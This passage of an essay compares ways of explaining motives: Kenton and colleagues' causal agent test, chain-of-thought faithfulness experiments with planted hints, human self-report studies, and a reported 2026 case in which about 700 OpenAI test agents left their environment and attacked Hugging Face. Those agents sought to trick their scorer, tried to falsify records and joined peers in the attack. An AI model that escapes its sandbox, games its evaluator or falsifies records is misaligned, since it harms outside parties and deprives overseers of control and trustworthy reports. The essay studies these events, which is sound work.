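The cook's explanation uses what Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to want and believe in its position, and predict that it will act sensibly on those wants and beliefs. This lets us predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen even if we know nothing about its code. Weber similarly compared conduct with a rational model, though he took motives to be real causes and not just aids to prediction.

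The intentional stance can be applied too easily. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it wanted to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. This causal test excludes the rock, which would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

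In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips into the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- **Heading right:** 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- **Heading left:** 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So it should head right. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the two figures swap. If the mouse then starts heading left, its choice depends on what the choice leads to. The experimenters could also make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, in which case it does best by heading away from the cheese.

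A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The experimenters give out cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up, and then change the ice. If the mouse no longer adjusts to the change, it had cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In principle, the same method could also answer Davidson's question of which of two welcome results a man acted for. If a man flips a switch that both lights the stairs and wakes a noisy neighbour, we can stop the switch from waking the neighbour and see whether the man still flips it.

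Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, but the proof assumes, among other things, that every agent always makes the best choice available. Real mice don't always do so, and a mouse that fails to adjust may have no interest in cheese, or it may not have noticed the change.

By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewired heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen successful behaviour. Training would have produced a different program in a different world, but the finished program is fixed and generally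 won't adapt.

This verdict seems to fit a game-playing program better than an agent built on a language model. If we tell the delivery robot that the left-hand door now leads to the cellar, it may go right without retraining, because its fixed program takes descriptions of its surroundings as input. It then passes the test for changes we can describe to it, though perhaps not for others.

### The planted hint

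Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. In the 36 + 59 example, the model gave its explanation after the answer. Reasoning written first can influence the answer, but it may not. Anthropic, in an article for general readers, raises the possibility that the model is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* to the extent that its steps correspond to the reasoning that actually produces the answer. As *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains, that underlying reasoning is hard to inspect, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in behaviour instead. One way is to plant a hint:

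1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to another answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is C.
3. Pick out the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Count how many of the written chains of thought in those cases admit that the hint played a part.

If the model switches to C on 30 questions out of 100 and mentions the hint in 12 of those 30, it has reported the hint's influence 40 per cent of the time. The true figure may differ somewhat, because a model that samples its words at random will switch a few answers even without the hint.

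Anthropic's 2025 study of such hints reached the conclusion in its title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three models trained to reason at length (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than models without this training. However, the experiment used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, and only one collection of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also finds that models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but still not entirely so.

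Researchers can also alter the written reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, as some did with earlier Claude models. If the answer stays the same whatever they do, the model was probably not relying on what it wrote. Kenton and colleagues use the same kind of test for goals, but they change something about the cheese instead of the written reasoning.

Work from 2026 makes it harder to give a single figure for how far to trust stated reasons. *Lie to Me* reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also describes research that separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, because a chain of thought can look faithful and still omit the factor an observer most needs to know. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the reasoning a model writes before answering diverges from its answer. If the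 hint appears only in the reasoning, a user who sees only the answer gets a worse explanation than someone who can read both.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that the most advanced ones relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which makes monitoring that reasoning likely to work. A model can add two small numbers without writing anything down, but it may be unable to plan a long piece of work that way. Even if it needs written reasoning to carry out a plan, it might not write down why it preferred that plan to another.

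### Stockings and detergent

People have the same trouble with their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because shoppers are used to looking at everything before they decide. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the researchers suggested that position might have affected their choice.

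In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pair was expected to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight tests of this kind, learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

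Nisbett and Wilson then asked directly about the word pairs and divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of how many the pairs had influenced. The calculation for planted hints is much the same. The results ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some words far more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced. An admission can therefore be as unreliable as a denial, and this may also be true when a model mentions a hint.

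Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by applying general theories about what causes what, rather than by observing how they came to act. Their reports will be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Someone who says she put up her umbrella because it was raining will be right, but nobody would say she chose a pair of stockings because of its position on the table, even when that was a cause. The experiments therefore don't refute Giddens, who treated people's own accounts as important but not conclusive evidence.

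Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related study found that participants did have some access to the causes of their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

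The arithmetic example looks like the same mistake. In both cases, the explanation gives a plausible general account of how such things happen instead of information about how this one happened. But researchers can check a model's explanation by examining its internal workings.

### A motive for 700 agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI at first said that they had done it to steal the solutions to their test, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents instead seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Two of the investigators work for METR and the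 third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Their evidence came largely from what the agents wrote. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, says the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for access they could share.

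The agents' beliefs also fit the new motive better. Many were already confident that nobody could solve their task legitimately, and they had found a way to produce the answers the scorer expected. But they thought the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the attack makes sense only once we know that the agents mistakenly believed there was one.

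The agents' activity against Hugging Face fell sharply when it yielded little about the scorer, as we would expect if their goal was to learn about it. This is only weak evidence of that goal, because many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time.

A causal test would have been better evidence. The investigators could have told fresh agents that the scorer looks only at the answer, and seen whether they still took an interest in Hugging Face. But OpenAI had shut down the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and the investigators couldn't query it. The evidence for the motive is therefore mainly the agents' stated reasons, though these are better evidence than the shoppers' were. The agents wrote them down while they were acting, during long and difficult work. And although the agents tried to falsify records of their actions, they showed little interest in disguising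 their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. This makes deliberate deception less likely, but it doesn't exclude the kind of honest-looking error in the explanation of 36 + 59.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack. They found these analysts unreliable and often too ready to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and worried that the resulting picture was too charitable. I think the motive they describe is still the most plausible one for the agents as a group, because the reasons, the beliefs and the general course of events fit together, but it is much less certain for any particular agent.

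### Motive and blame

None of these explanations requires free will. Tracing a calculation requires only causes. A fully deterministic system can pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because the test depends on what the system would do if its actions had different effects, not on what else it might have done in exactly the same situation. A stated reason is accurate if the factor it cites made the difference to the action, which is also possible in a deterministic world. So learning that an agent attacked Hugging Face to find out about the scorer doesn't show whether it could have refrained, except in Moore's everyday sense that it would have refrained if its aims or beliefs had been different.

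The explanations also leave much of the question of responsibility open. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. If a person had written that an attack was unethical and then joined it, a court would take the statement as strong evidence that he knew what he was doing. With a model, we would first have to show that its words about ethics were connected to what it did. Even then, blame as Barnes describes it works only on those who care what others think, whereas developers can retrain a model whether or not it cares.

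The people who built and tested the agents are easier to hold responsible than the agents, but we learn little about those people from the agents' motives. The test instructions prohibited what the agents were trying to do, so nobody had told them to cheat. But the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks were unintentionally impossible, and Wijk and colleagues think impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. One researcher also pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in.

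The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. As with the thermostat, a system's goals may come from the process that made it, but even a complete history of the training wouldn't establish fault. We would also need to know what OpenAI's staff could have foreseen before July and what precautions they could have taken.
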